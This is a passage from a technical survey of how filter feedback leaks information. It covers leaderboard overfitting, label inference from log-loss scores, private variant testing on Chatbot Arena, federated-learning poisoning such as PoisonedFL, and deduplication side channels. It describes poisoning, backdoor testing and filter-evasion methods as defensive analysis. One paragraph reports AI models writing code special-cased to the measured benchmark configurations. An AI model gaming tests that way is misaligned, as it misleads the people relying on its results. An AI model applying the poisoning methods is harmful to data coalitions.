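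Blum and Hardt measure the leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any time, between the published score and the best true accuracy among the submissions so far. With a suitable margin, this error is very likely to be at most of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can reach order √(k/n), which grows much faster than the Ladder's bound as the number of submissions, k, increases. With 4,000 labels, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises the Ladder's bound by about 13 percent but makes √(k/n) about 32 times as large.

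The proof counts possible histories, as does the argument for capping rejections in a yes-or-no filter. With a margin of 0.05, the published score can rise at most 20 times after the first submission. The reply stays the same between rises, so the participant's next submission depends only on when the earlier rises came and how large they were. For k submissions and a margin of η, there are roughly k^(1/η) possible histories, ignoring smaller factors. If the leaderboard published exact scores, the number of possible histories would multiply with every submission.

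If a submission is chosen in advance, its held-out accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²n). To make such a gap unlikely for every submission in every history, ε²n must exceed about (1/η)·log k. Reducing the margin η makes the published score finer but allows more histories, which requires a larger ε. The total error, ε + η, is smallest when both are near (log k/n)^(1/3).

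Blum and Hardt prove that every scoring method has an error of at least order √(log k/n), even if the participant fixes all the submissions beforehand. For example, the best of 1,000 random lists scored on 4,000 labels will beat 50% accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points through luck alone. In their experiment, the Ladder's published score stayed within the range that such luck explains.

They also tested how the Ladder would affect honest participants, using 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings barely changed, and the few swaps near the top were between teams whose scores did not differ significantly. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the test shows only that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking. The Ladder would be a bigger problem for a hospital repairing its data, because the published score might not move even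 if the hospital fixed a unit error and improved the model by two points.

### Where the protection runs out

Zheng showed that the margin and the rounding have the same effect, so a leaderboard that displays each participant's best score so far, rounded to a multiple of η, works as well as the original Ladder. The organiser is therefore choosing a display precision. If it is too coarse, participants of different quality get the same score, and if it is too fine, the scores reveal enough for participants to overfit.

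The safe precision is coarser than most organisers would like. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Zheng's analysis requires 1,000 labels for a precision of 0.1 and a million for 0.01. A coalition of hospitals is unlikely to have a million labelled patient records to spare. With the constants included, 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions support a precision of only about 0.2 at 95 percent confidence. These are worst-case figures, and Zheng found no attack that came close to them, so the Ladder may perform better in practice than the theory guarantees.

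Replacing the fixed margin with an adaptive one can make a leaderboard easier to attack. Blum and Hardt also proposed a version that publishes a new score if a statistical test finds the improvement significant. The test requires less improvement when the new predictions are closer to the previous best. Zheng's attacker changes only two guesses at a time, which lowers the required improvement to about 1.4 labels. If both changes are correct, the submission gains two labels and passes. The score then climbs step by step, as it would if the organiser published every score.

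Showing exact ranks instead of scores also fails, because a participant with two accounts can change one guess at a time and see whether one account overtakes the other. Extra accounts also weaken the Ladder. In Zheng's bound, the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts. The Ladder offers no protection against a participant who opens a new account for every submission, because each new account gets a fresh score. Verified membership would solve this for the five hospitals, as it does for rejection caps.

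The most damaging attack on the Ladder needs only one account but a great many submissions. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, studied medical competitions, where held-out sets are small. Their attacker has a long list of possible predictors, such as measurements from brain scans, and submits a simple model for each one in turn. The last submission to change the published score identifies a predictor that happens to fit the hidden patients. The attacker keeps that predictor, tries each remaining one alongside it, and repeats the process.

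One simulation had 120 patients, about 40 of whom were used to compute the leaderboard scores, and 1,000 predictors with no real connection to the outcome. After ten rounds, which take nearly 10,000 submissions, the published error had fallen to about 0.4, while the true error was still expected to be near 1. On this scale, 1 means doing no better than guessing the average for everyone. The attack also caused overfitting on real brain-scan measurements from 628 people when the researchers shuffled the outcomes so that nothing could truly predict them. A stricter significance test reduced the overfitting.

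This doesn't contradict Blum and Hardt's theorem, which covers scores between 0 and 1. With 40 patients, the theorem's error bound would be too wide to be useful anyway. But it does show that although a coarse score reveals less per submission, a participant with unlimited submissions can make up for that by submitting more often. Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried adding random noise to the published score, which slowed the attack, but they point out that someone who can resubmit the same model many times can average the noise away. They conclude that the organiser still has to limit submissions or check for near-identical ones, but that coarse or noisy scores allow a higher limit, perhaps 30 or 300 submissions where an ordinary leaderboard might allow three.

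The right limit on answers depends on the size of the held-out set. Twenty exact scores, or even twenty one-bit answers, allow a false gain of about two percentage points when the set has 4,000 labels and about ten points when it has 200.

### Reading the labels from the score

Besides helping a participant improve their score, the same feedback can reveal the held-out labels, which for a hospital coalition may be other people's diagnoses.

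Exact accuracy scores can reveal hidden labels one at a time. If a participant changes one prediction and submits again, the score rises or falls by 1/n, and the direction reveals that label. Other scores disclose many labels at once. Competitions often use log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the participant gave to the correct label. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proved that one exact log-loss score can reveal every label in the set. The attacker only has to choose the submitted probabilities and needs neither a model nor access to the cases.

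Their method relies on the fact that every whole number has a unique set of prime factors. In their example, the attacker assigns the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 to five hidden labels, then submits 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12 as the probabilities that each label is 1. Suppose the true labels are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The probabilities given to the correct labels are 1/3, 3/4, 5/6, 1/8 and 11/12, and their product is 165/6,912. The log-loss is −ln(165/6,912)/5, or about 0.747. The attacker knows the denominator in advance and can therefore recover 165 from the score. Since 165 is 3 × 5 × 11, the second, third and fifth labels must be 1.

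With thousands of labels the numbers become enormous, and a real score has too few digits to tell them apart. A six-digit score can carry about 20 bits, so recovering 4,000 labels would take at least 200 submissions. Aggarwal and colleagues handle limited precision by recovering a few labels at a time.

Small errors in the score don't stop the attack if the attacker knows how large they can be. Log-loss has no upper limit, so the attacker can choose probabilities extreme enough that the possible scores differ by more than the errors, though working out the labels may then take an impractical amount of computation. Blum and Hardt mention that Kaggle often clips the loss, which should limit the gap between scores. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) cites an attack on a different measure, AUC, which scores how well predictions rank positive cases above negative ones. The attack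 recovers all the labels with at most two queries per label.

In an enclave, these attacks would work directly if the coalition let members submit predictions for hidden patients. A hospital that submits training data has some control over the predictions, but less, because it can influence them only through the model. Suppose a patient is in the held-out set, and hospital A knows the patient's blood results from a referral letter but not the eventual diagnosis. A submits its dataset twice, the second time with an extra invented record that has the same blood results and the label "ill". If the extra record changes only that patient's prediction, from healthy to ill, the change in exact accuracy reveals the diagnosis.

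The Ladder would usually hide a change to one label. But it has no privacy guarantee, because a single patient's label can determine whether a submission clears the margin. An attacker who had brought a submission to just below the margin could use the Ladder to test one patient's label.

### Private trials on AI leaderboards

Leaderboards for large AI models provide recent evidence on what happens when some participants can try many versions and show only the best. The best-known dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested several private variants of a model on the site and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

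To see what a company could gain from this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but they report about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another, which is hard to reconcile.

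Arena, which runs the site, replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of quality between variants and was unrelated to its real data. Arena calculated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes come in. It also noted that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can publish the higher of two equally good results benefits from this kind of random difference.

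The reply's stronger point is about new votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a provider test several variants and receive the results privately. If the provider releases one of them, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. Luck from the test period gradually disappears because the new votes had no part in choosing the variant. A filter with a fixed held-out set has no such correction, so its false gains remain until somebody replaces the records.

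The leader of a noisy ranking has usually been lucky, so its score is usually too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that this effect raised the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points on 14 fixed benchmarks for AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points for the two tied leaders among 173 models. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping a benchmark private does not remove this effect, because it comes from the small number of tasks.

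Similar variants produce less of this luck than independent ones, because they succeed and fail on mostly the same questions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how alike they are. A hospital that resubmits mostly the same records would get a similar reduction. But the calculation assumes that the provider fixed its variants before seeing any results, so the reduction can't be relied on against an adaptive attacker.

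Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on a public leaderboard and found that in 391 of them the lead lacked statistical support, even without any hidden selection. If differences between hospitals' datasets are often this small compared with the noise, a filter that rounds its scores heavily will mostly withhold information the hospitals couldn't have used.

Overfitting can also happen without anyone trying to cheat. Gallego had three AI models write and repeatedly revise programs for graphics processors, keeping a revision only if it ran faster on a set of measured configurations. Of 53 programs that improved on those configurations, 16 failed to improve on one that the search had never measured. One program became about eight times faster on the measured configurations but 10 percent slower on the hidden one. The models had no instructions to game the test, but they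 wrote special code for the measured configurations. They received detailed timings after each attempt, which is more information than a bare verdict would give. Still, an honest hospital that keeps adjusting its data until the score goes up could overfit in the same way.

It is hard to judge from the number of submissions how often this happens in practice. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract puzzles, had given out about 10,000 scores from the same 100 private tasks. In principle, a single attacker could have learned all the answers from that many scores. But the scores went to many separate teams, and the organisers described overfitting as a risk.

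### Scoring data instead of predictions

A leaderboard compares submitted predictions with the labels, which takes a fraction of a second. A filter that judges data by usefulness may first have to train a model on the data, as *SecDVA*'s definition of value requires. If training takes hours, a contributor will not get 1,000 scores. But operators have good reason to save money by training a smaller stand-in model or estimating the data's effect without training. Either shortcut makes scoring fast enough to repeat many times.

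A contributor also has less control than a competitor, because it submits training records rather than predictions. Random lists of guesses are useful to a competitor because each list happens to get different labels right. Hospital A could try something similar by submitting random subsets of its records, keeping those that scored well and combining them. Models trained on these subsets would make mostly the same predictions, so the false gain per submission should be smaller than in the table above, though no published experiment appears to have measured it. If the filter trains on A's records together with everyone else's, A has even less influence.

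However, the held-out set is likely to be small. A coalition working on a rare disease might be able to hold out a few hundred patients, and the table shows how quickly a set of 200 becomes unreliable. A false score also does more harm here. It may get a contributor paid or get poisoned data into training, whereas overfitting Kaggle's public leaderboard gains a competitor nothing once the final ranking comes out.

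*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on examples that have never contributed to a reported score. Kaggle's division of the labels would also work well for an enclave, which could use one held-out set for trial runs and another for the final decision. If the coalition has only 400 held-out patients, splitting them evenly would leave 200 in each set and make both scores noisier.

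The split protects the decision, but every exact score still leaks information about the labels of patients in the trial set. The coalition could avoid this by using public records for the trial runs, though hospital A could then test poisoned data privately, as it could with any public rule. The secret set would be used once for each contributor, so five hospitals would receive five answers from it.

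## Federated learning, where the shared model reveals what was filtered

An operator could withhold verdicts and scores to try to stop contributors learning from them. In federated learning, the server usually doesn't tell participants whether it used their model updates. But every participant receives the new model, which depends on the updates the server used.

Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current model to the participants, known as clients, or to a random selection of them. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and returns an update, which lists the changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, often by simple averaging, and adds the result to the model. If w_t stands for the parameters after round t and g_t for the combined update, then

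w_t = w_(t−1) + g_t.

A client that keeps two successive models can subtract one from the other and get g_t, which contains whatever got past the filter.

Servers can filter in several ways. The Multi-Krum rule keeps only the updates that lie closest to other updates. Other rules treat each parameter separately, either taking the median of the clients' values or dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging (the trimmed mean).

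### Reading a verdict from the model

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) describes PoisonedFL, an attack in which the attacker infers from the shared model whether the server filtered its updates. The attacker runs fake clients that have no data, does not know which filter the server uses, and wants the model to fail on as many inputs as possible. Before training starts, the attacker randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down, and all the fake clients push in those directions in every round. Earlier attacks kept changing direction, so their effects partly cancelled out.

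The random pattern also helps the attacker judge whether the fake updates got past the filter. The attacker compares the current model with one from about 50 rounds earlier and counts the parameters that moved in the pattern's direction. About half would match by chance if the filter had removed the fake updates, but more would match if some had got through. If chance alone would produce that many matches at most 1 percent of the time, the attacker concludes that the attack is working. Otherwise, it assumes that the server filtered the updates and makes the next ones smaller.

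This test can detect a very faint trace of poison because models have so many parameters. With a million parameters, chance produces 500,000 matches, give or take about 500, so a count of 501,163, or 50.12 percent, is enough to be significant at the 1 percent level. The attacker therefore gets a yes-or-no verdict that the server never sent, but only for the fake clients as a group.

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets: handwritten digits, handwritten characters, clothing photographs, small colour photographs and shopping records. There were 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and the server picked a random tenth of them in each round. They tested each dataset with eight defences and with plain averaging, for a total of 45 combinations. In 29 of these, the final model was at best slightly more accurate than random guessing. The attack had the least effect on the shopping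 records with a filter called FLAME, where it raised the error from 12 to 28 percent.

It is less clear how much the inferred verdicts contributed. Xie and colleagues compared the full attack with a version that always sent enormous updates. The two did about equally well against the median and the trimmed mean, but the full attack did much better against defences that discard whole updates, such as Multi-Krum, where an attacker would expect to benefit from knowing what the server discards. But the full attack also matched the size of its updates to the model's latest change, and the comparison did not separate the effect of that matching from the effect of testing for filtering. A version with moderate updates and no test would have shown what the test added.

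*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) later replicated PoisonedFL with 20 percent of clients malicious and also found mixed results. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on the small colour photographs in the two studies.

| Defence | Xie and colleagues | Mouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 56 | 38 |
| Trimmed mean | 55 | 51 |
| Multi-Krum | 55 | 3 |
| FLAME | 43 | 9 |
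| FLTrust | 54 | 6 |

The attack still worked against the two rules that treat parameters separately, but it mostly failed against the other three, which assess each update as a whole. These include Multi-Krum, where adapting to the filter had seemed to help most. The studies' different set-ups may explain the different results. The second study had 50 clients and about 255 rounds on this dataset, while Xie and colleagues trained their digit classifier for more than 2,000 rounds. If each test covers the previous 50 rounds, 255 rounds give the attacker only five separate periods to learn from. The second study also used a different and more accurate model.

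Mouri and colleagues' own attack uses the shared models in another way. Its malicious clients don't communicate with one another, but each measures how much the model normally changes between rounds and keeps its poison within that range. When the server used FLAME, the attack lowered accuracy on the same photographs by 68 points. When the server used FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset, accuracy fell by only 9 points. So even when the server hides its decisions, a client can estimate the size of a normal update from the sequence of models.

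Mouri and colleagues object that FLTrust violates a basic principle of federated learning because it requires the server to hold data. That objection would not apply to an enclave, which holds everyone's data anyway.

### How many clients an attacker can control

PoisonedFL used one fake client for every five genuine ones. With only 60 fake clients, one for every 20 genuine ones, the attack still broke most of the defences on the colour photographs, but not Multi-Krum or FLAME.

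Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that such shares of malicious clients are unrealistic in deployed systems. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25 percent of the clients. They put the practical limit at about 0.1 percent of clients for an attacker who can only change the data on a phone, and 0.01 percent for one who breaks into the phone and changes the update itself. At those shares, the accuracy of a character classifier trained by plain averaging fell from 83.4 percent to 81.4 percent under the first attack and 73.4 percent under the second. A ten-point loss is serious, but simple filters kept the loss below one point in most settings, even when 1 percent of clients were malicious.

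Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, allow attackers a larger share of clients, between 1 and 10 percent, but require the server to choose clients at random. They calculate that if the server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 for a 99 percent chance of having at least four among the ten. Attacks that looked strong under idealised conditions became unstable under realistic ones, and their success depended more on the dataset. But the server in these tests used plain averaging with no filter, so the results provide little evidence about verdicts inferred from the shared model.

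Tests can also make defences look stronger than they are. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30 percent tested only on one dataset of handwritten digits, which is naturally hard to poison, and about 40 percent used simplistic attacks.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) partly answers the objection. An attacker doesn't need to own or break into phones, because free software can imitate many of them on one computer. Mozaffari and colleagues consider this a realistic threat to apps built on poorly protected platforms, but not to Apple's Siri or Google's keyboard, Gboard, which have defences against fake accounts. They therefore agree with the objection about Gboard, which Xie and colleagues give as an example of a system that an attacker could flood with imitation phones.

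The argument about numbers does not apply to a small coalition. If one of five hospitals is dishonest, the attacker controls 20 percent of the clients, and there is no reason for the server to leave that hospital out of any round. The hospitals' protection is that they know one another. Xie and colleagues concede that their attack would be harder to carry out among verified institutions, and Shejwalkar and colleagues add that hospitals and banks have contracts and professionally maintained software.

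The enclave gives further protection because hospital A submits records and the enclave computes the updates. A hospital can therefore produce only updates that result from training on some set of records, whereas a client in PoisonedFL can put any numbers in its update. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the restriction with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data can produce a slope of 50. In their simulations with 50 institutions, poisoned data had no useful effect for the attacker, even with plain averaging. But that attacker wanted to lower the model's overall accuracy, and the experiments did not cover backdoors.

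### Finding out who else is taking part

The shared model can also reveal information about other clients if the filter compares clients with one another. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated this with FoolsGold, a defence meant to stop one party from running several clients. FoolsGold assumes that honest clients have different data and so send different updates, while an attacker's clients all push in the same direction. In effect, it deduplicates updates instead of records, by adding up each client's updates over time, finding the other client whose total is most similar, and reducing the influence of both if the similarity is high.

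This makes one client's influence depend on another client's data. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain person's phone is helping to train a face classifier. The attacker joins the training with other photographs of that person. If the phone is taking part, the two clients send similar updates, FoolsGold scales both down, and the model hardly improves on the attacker's photographs. If it is not, the attacker's updates count in full and the model improves on them. The attacker only has to measure the model's error on its own photographs before and after joining.

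Debenedetti and colleagues tried this with five clients, each holding 90 photographs, most of them of one person. The attacker joined in round 20 with 50 different photographs of the target's person and compared the average error over 15 rounds before and after. It was right 85 percent of the time about whether the target was present. An attacker without this channel was right 67.5 percent of the time, even with the unrealistic advantage of a decision threshold set from the runs it had to judge.

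The test covered only two target people, with ten runs each. If each run was done once with the target and once without, the percentages correspond to 34 and 27 correct answers out of 40, and luck could explain part of the difference. The photographs also suited the attack, since the updates of clients with different people's faces are easy to tell apart. The mechanism is hard to doubt, because FoolsGold is designed to scale down similar clients.

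Five hospitals already know who the members are, so hospital A would learn nothing from detecting another member's presence. But A could use the same method to find out whether any other member has many patients with a particular condition, by submitting records of such patients and checking whether the model learned from them. Nobody appears to have tested this. On a data market, sellers may want to stay anonymous, so their presence alone could be sensitive.

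The attack also harms its target, because FoolsGold reduces the honest client's influence too. Two honest hospitals with similar patients could lose influence in the same way without any attacker. The defence is also unreliable at its main task. Mouri and colleagues found that it did badly against a few malicious clients, better against more, and worse again as their share rose further.

### Guarantees against an attacker who sees everything

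If the shared model reveals how the filter behaves, a safer defence would still work when the attacker knows everything about it. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much damage such an attacker could do. In the paper's set-up, a model learns from one data point at a time. The attacker sees the model's parameters after every step and can use them to choose the next poisoned point.

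Two assumptions limit the attacker. Each incoming point is poisoned with a fixed probability, and poisoned points must stay within a known range, such as the range that a public filter accepts. Under these conditions, the attacker's long-run average damage is at most

the maximum over θ and z of ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ).

Here θ is the current parameters, z is the poisoned point the attacker would send, and θ′ is the parameters after the next step. The function ℓ(θ) measures the damage, E is the average over random outcomes, including whether the next point is poisoned, and λ can be any function the defender chooses.

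Let c be the maximum. The damage at each step is at most c plus the expected fall in λ. Over many steps, the rises and falls in λ cancel, except for the difference between its first and last values. If λ is bounded, this difference becomes negligible when averaged over a long run, so the average damage is at most c. This holds whatever the attacker knows, because the maximum covers every permitted poison in every possible state. A well-chosen λ lowers c, which makes the bound more useful.

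A running average is a simpler example. Suppose a program estimates the mean of a blood marker by moving its estimate a small fraction of the way towards each new value. If 2 percent of the values are poisoned, and the filter rejects any value more than 50 units from the true mean, the poison can shift the expected estimate by at most 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit in the long run. This holds even if the attacker sees every estimate and knows the filter's limits.

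Bose and colleagues derived such bounds, called certificates, for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers. They tested the classifiers on pairs of image types and on ratings of AI-written answers. With 1 to 5 percent of the image data poisoned, the attacks they tried did less damage than the certified maximum. They also used the certificates to choose training settings that give up a little accuracy to reduce that maximum.

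The method is not yet ready to protect a hospital coalition. A hospital that supplies a fifth of the records could poison 20 percent of the data, well outside the tested range. Computing a certificate also requires knowing what clean data look like, so Bose and colleagues choose settings on similar datasets and hope they carry over. The certificate limits the average damage over a long run, so the particular model that an enclave releases could be worse than average. ServiceNow, which employs one of the researchers, describes uses such as fraud detection and image recognition in its summary, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, but the paper leaves deep neural networks to future work.

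Simpler limits also work without secrecy. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping how much data each client could contribute was highly effective against poisoned data. Xie and colleagues tested another approach, FLCert, which trains several models on separate groups of clients and combines their predictions by vote. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model. PoisonedFL defeated FLCert because its 240 fake clients were enough to reach every group.

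Voting would suit five verified hospitals better. If each hospital's records trained a separate model, a dishonest hospital would control one vote in five. On a yes-or-no diagnosis, it could change the result only when the other four models split two against two. But each model would learn from only one hospital's patients, which would lose much of the benefit of pooling the data.

### Releasing one model or one every round

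Federated learning has to share the model throughout training because clients need the current version to compute their next updates. An enclave that holds all the records can train without revealing any intermediate model.

This removes most of what the attacks above relied on. PoisonedFL compares models across dozens of rounds and adjusts its updates in between, and the FoolsGold test compares the model before and after the attacker joins. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attacker who cannot see the current model cannot adapt its poison to it. They also note that the model a phone uses day to day is separate from the one being trained, so querying the phone's model reveals nothing about the current state of the one in training.

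If hospital A has planted a backdoor, it can still test the finished model, once released, on a scan with the chosen mark and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, the poison got past the filter and worked. If not, either the filter caught the poison or there was too little of it, and A can't easily tell which. The attack on duplicate removal described at the start also needed only a finished model.

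Releasing only finished models helps mainly by giving attackers far fewer chances to adapt. A coalition that retrains four times a year would take more than twelve years to release 50 models, while PoisonedFL examines 50 rounds in a single test. If A learned only one bit from each release, a year's releases would allow 2⁴ = 16 possible histories, and by the counting argument for submission budgets, A's chance of success could rise at most sixteenfold. That limit is optimistic for the coalition, because a model with a million parameters can reveal far more than one bit, especially if A can inspect the parameters instead of only sending the model inputs. A can also compare successive releases to see what changed, so a coalition that updates its old model every week is closer to federated learning.

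Hospitals may have good reasons to see intermediate models, such as stopping a failing run before it uses up the computing budget. The enclave could instead report the model's accuracy on public test records every few hours. This reveals less than the model does, but a dishonest hospital could still check whether accuracy changed after its data entered training, so each report counts as another answer.

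## Duplicate checks that disclose what others submitted

A filter that removes duplicates must compare each record with everyone else's, so its decisions depend on data that the contributor is not supposed to see. Cloud storage companies ran into this problem long before anyone proposed pooling hospital records in an enclave. Storage researchers also worked out exactly how much a filter can hide by randomizing its responses, and how much overhead this adds.

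### "Already stored"

Customers of a storage service often upload the same films, installers and documents, so the company saves space by keeping one copy of each. It can also save bandwidth by checking for a copy before the upload. The customer's software first sends a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and the server requests the file only if it finds no match. If the server doesn't request the file, the customer learns that somebody has already stored it there.

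Harnik, Pinkas and Shulman-Peleg drew attention to this leak in *Side Channels in Cloud Services* (2010), after finding it in tests of Dropbox and Mozy, then popular services. *Definitions for Plaintext-Existence Hiding in Cloud Storage* (Boyd, Davies and colleagues, 2018) summarises the three uses Harnik and colleagues saw for the leak. Someone could check whether an incriminating file is on the server, guess the contents of a private file, or pass a secret message by storing or not storing an agreed file.

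Guessing contents is the most worrying of these for hospitals. Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2017), in *Bandwidth-efficient Storage Services for Mitigating Side Channel Attack*, give the example of Alice, who knows everything in her colleague Bob's payroll document except his salary. Salaries at the company are multiples of 1,000 from 5,000 to 15,000, so she uploads 11 versions of the document, one for each possible salary. The server skips the version it already stores, which shows her Bob's salary. Hospital A could learn a diagnosis in the same way if it knew the rest of a patient's record and the filter reported exact duplicates.

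Encryption does not prevent this if the server can still recognise duplicates, usually because identical files produce identical ciphertexts. Skipping an upload still reveals the match. An enclave's replies also reveal matches, as explained earlier.

The storage company could stop the leak by accepting every upload in full and removing duplicates afterwards, but it would lose the bandwidth saving. An enclave must receive every record anyway, and an honest hospital doesn't need to fix anything when its record is a duplicate, so the enclave can drop duplicates without reporting them. It would also need to send its replies at fixed times. *DUPEFS*, a study of the ZFS and Btrfs file systems, found that timing alone can reveal whether the system already held a piece of data.

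### A random number of copies

Storage companies did not want to hide every duplicate, so Harnik and colleagues proposed hiding only some of them. For each file, the server secretly draws a random threshold and requests that many uploads of the file before it starts telling customers that it already has a copy.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. Alice uploads the same file repeatedly and counts how often the server requests it. Her count equals the threshold if nobody else has uploaded the file, and is one lower if one other person has, because that person's upload used up one of the requests.

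| Requests Alice counts | Probability if nobody else has the file | Probability if one other person has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/20 |
| Any given number from 1 to 19 | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| 20 | 1/20 | 0 |

Alice can be certain that somebody else has the file if the count is 0, and that nobody else does if it is 20. Any other count is equally likely in both situations, so she learns nothing from it. She therefore gets a certain answer one time in 20. If she started at even odds, her best guess would be right 52.5 percent of the time.

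Random thresholds also work against the payroll attack. Using a separate one for each of the 11 versions reduces Alice's chance of identifying Bob's salary from 100 percent to 14.1 percent, compared with 9.1 percent for a blind guess. Boyd and colleagues proved that the two problems are equivalent in general, so a threshold that hides whether a file is on the server also hides which of several candidates is there.

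Armknecht, Boyd and colleagues (2017), in *Side channels in deduplication*, proved a limit on how well any such disguise can do. Toorani (2017), in *Cryptography for Cloud Security*, a set of lecture slides by one of the same researchers, gives the details. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the probabilities of each threshold, and p₀ is zero, the leak is

Δ = ½ · (|p₀ − p₁| + |p₁ − p₂| + |p₂ − p₃| + …).

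The leak is how much the distribution of Alice's counts changes when it shifts by one step. The bandwidth overhead is the average threshold, because the server requests that many full uploads before it can start saving bandwidth. If the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to B, the leak is 1/B and the overhead is (B + 1)/2 uploads.

No other distribution has a smaller leak for the same average number of uploads. The probabilities start at zero, rise to a largest value and eventually return to zero, so the differences between successive probabilities add up to at least twice that value. Hence no single threshold can have a probability above Δ. Within that limit, the average is lowest when each of the lowest thresholds has probability Δ until the total reaches one, which is the even spread. A 5 percent leak therefore requires 10.5 uploads per file on average, and a 1 percent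 leak requires 50.5.

Disguises without randomness are less effective. Many services split files into chunks of about 8 kilobytes and request only the chunks they lack. Alice then uploads nothing for the correct payroll version and one chunk for each wrong one. A server could hide this difference by always requesting at least one chunk, but Zuo and colleagues point out that Alice can add a new random chunk to every version, so that the server requests one chunk for the correct version and two for the others. In their own scheme, the server requests a random number of extra chunks.

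A good threshold can also fail because another part of the system reveals whether someone else has the file. Boyd and colleagues describe a 2015 protocol by Jian Liu, N. Asokan and Benny Pinkas in which customers who already hold a file help a newcomer obtain its encryption key. An attacker could ask for the key twice without uploading anything. If the two keys matched, another customer who was online had the file.

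### Random thresholds in an enclave

A one-in-20 chance of a leak may be tolerable for one payroll document, but hospital A could test a thousand patients. If all of them were in other hospitals' data, it would confirm about 50 with certainty. In differential privacy terms, ε = 0 and δ = 0.05, and δ here is the chance that the check fully reveals a patient's presence in the data.

Patients who appear in several datasets are less protected. Three existing copies would move the count by three steps, and A would get a definite answer in three cases in 20.

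If the filter deleted its count and drew a new threshold whenever a hospital withdrew a record, A could repeat the test. After 20 independent draws, A would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one certain answer. Boyd and colleagues mention a related danger in storage, where deleting a file's counter along with the file can allow further attacks.

For the five hospitals, not reporting duplicates gives better protection than a random threshold and uses no extra bandwidth. A random threshold might make sense on a data market that pays only for records it does not already have. There, a seller can tell from the payment whether a record was new, so the operator would have to pay for some duplicates to hide which records it already had.

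### Removing duplicates from training data

A duplicate filter can reveal what others submitted even if contributors never see its decisions, because those decisions also affect the model. Developers remove duplicates from training data mainly because models memorise repeated examples more easily. Debenedetti and colleagues studied how this precaution can expose the records it is meant to protect.

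Exact removal finds identical records. Approximate removal also finds near-copies, which are records whose similarity score is above a cut-off. Either kind of filter can delete every copy or keep one, and developers have used both approaches. Keeping one seems more natural, but deleting every copy is simpler to program.

Even when nobody wants to spy, deleting all copies means that hospital A could remove a hospital B patient from the training data by submitting a copy of the patient's record. A dishonest contributor with matching records could use this to remove a rare disease from the data.

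To find out whether a target picture is in the training data, the attacker plants a copy of it with a wrong label. If the target is not in the data, the copy stays, and the model tends to memorise the wrong label. If the target is there, the filter deletes both, and the model is not trained on the wrong label. The attacker then checks how confidently the finished model gives that label. This works well because a model is far more likely to memorise a mislabelled picture than an ordinary one.

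Approximate duplicate removal that keeps one copy is harder to attack, because the planted picture might be the one kept. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore planted eight altered pictures, each similar enough to the target to count as a duplicate of it, but not of one another. Most of them stayed in the data when the target was absent, but when it was present, the filter treated them as one group and usually kept a single picture.

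They tested 250 targets from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs, and trained each model on a random half of the collection plus the planted pictures. The table shows how many of the targets in the training data each attack identified while wrongly naming only 0.01 percent of those outside it.

| Duplicate removal | Planted pictures | Targets identified |
|---|---|---|
| None, standard attack | 0 | 2.6% |
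| None, earlier attack with planted copies | 8 | 6.3% |
| Exact, keeps one | 1 | 40.9% |
| Approximate, keeps one | 8 | 90.4% |
| Exact or approximate, deletes all | 1 | 98.0% |

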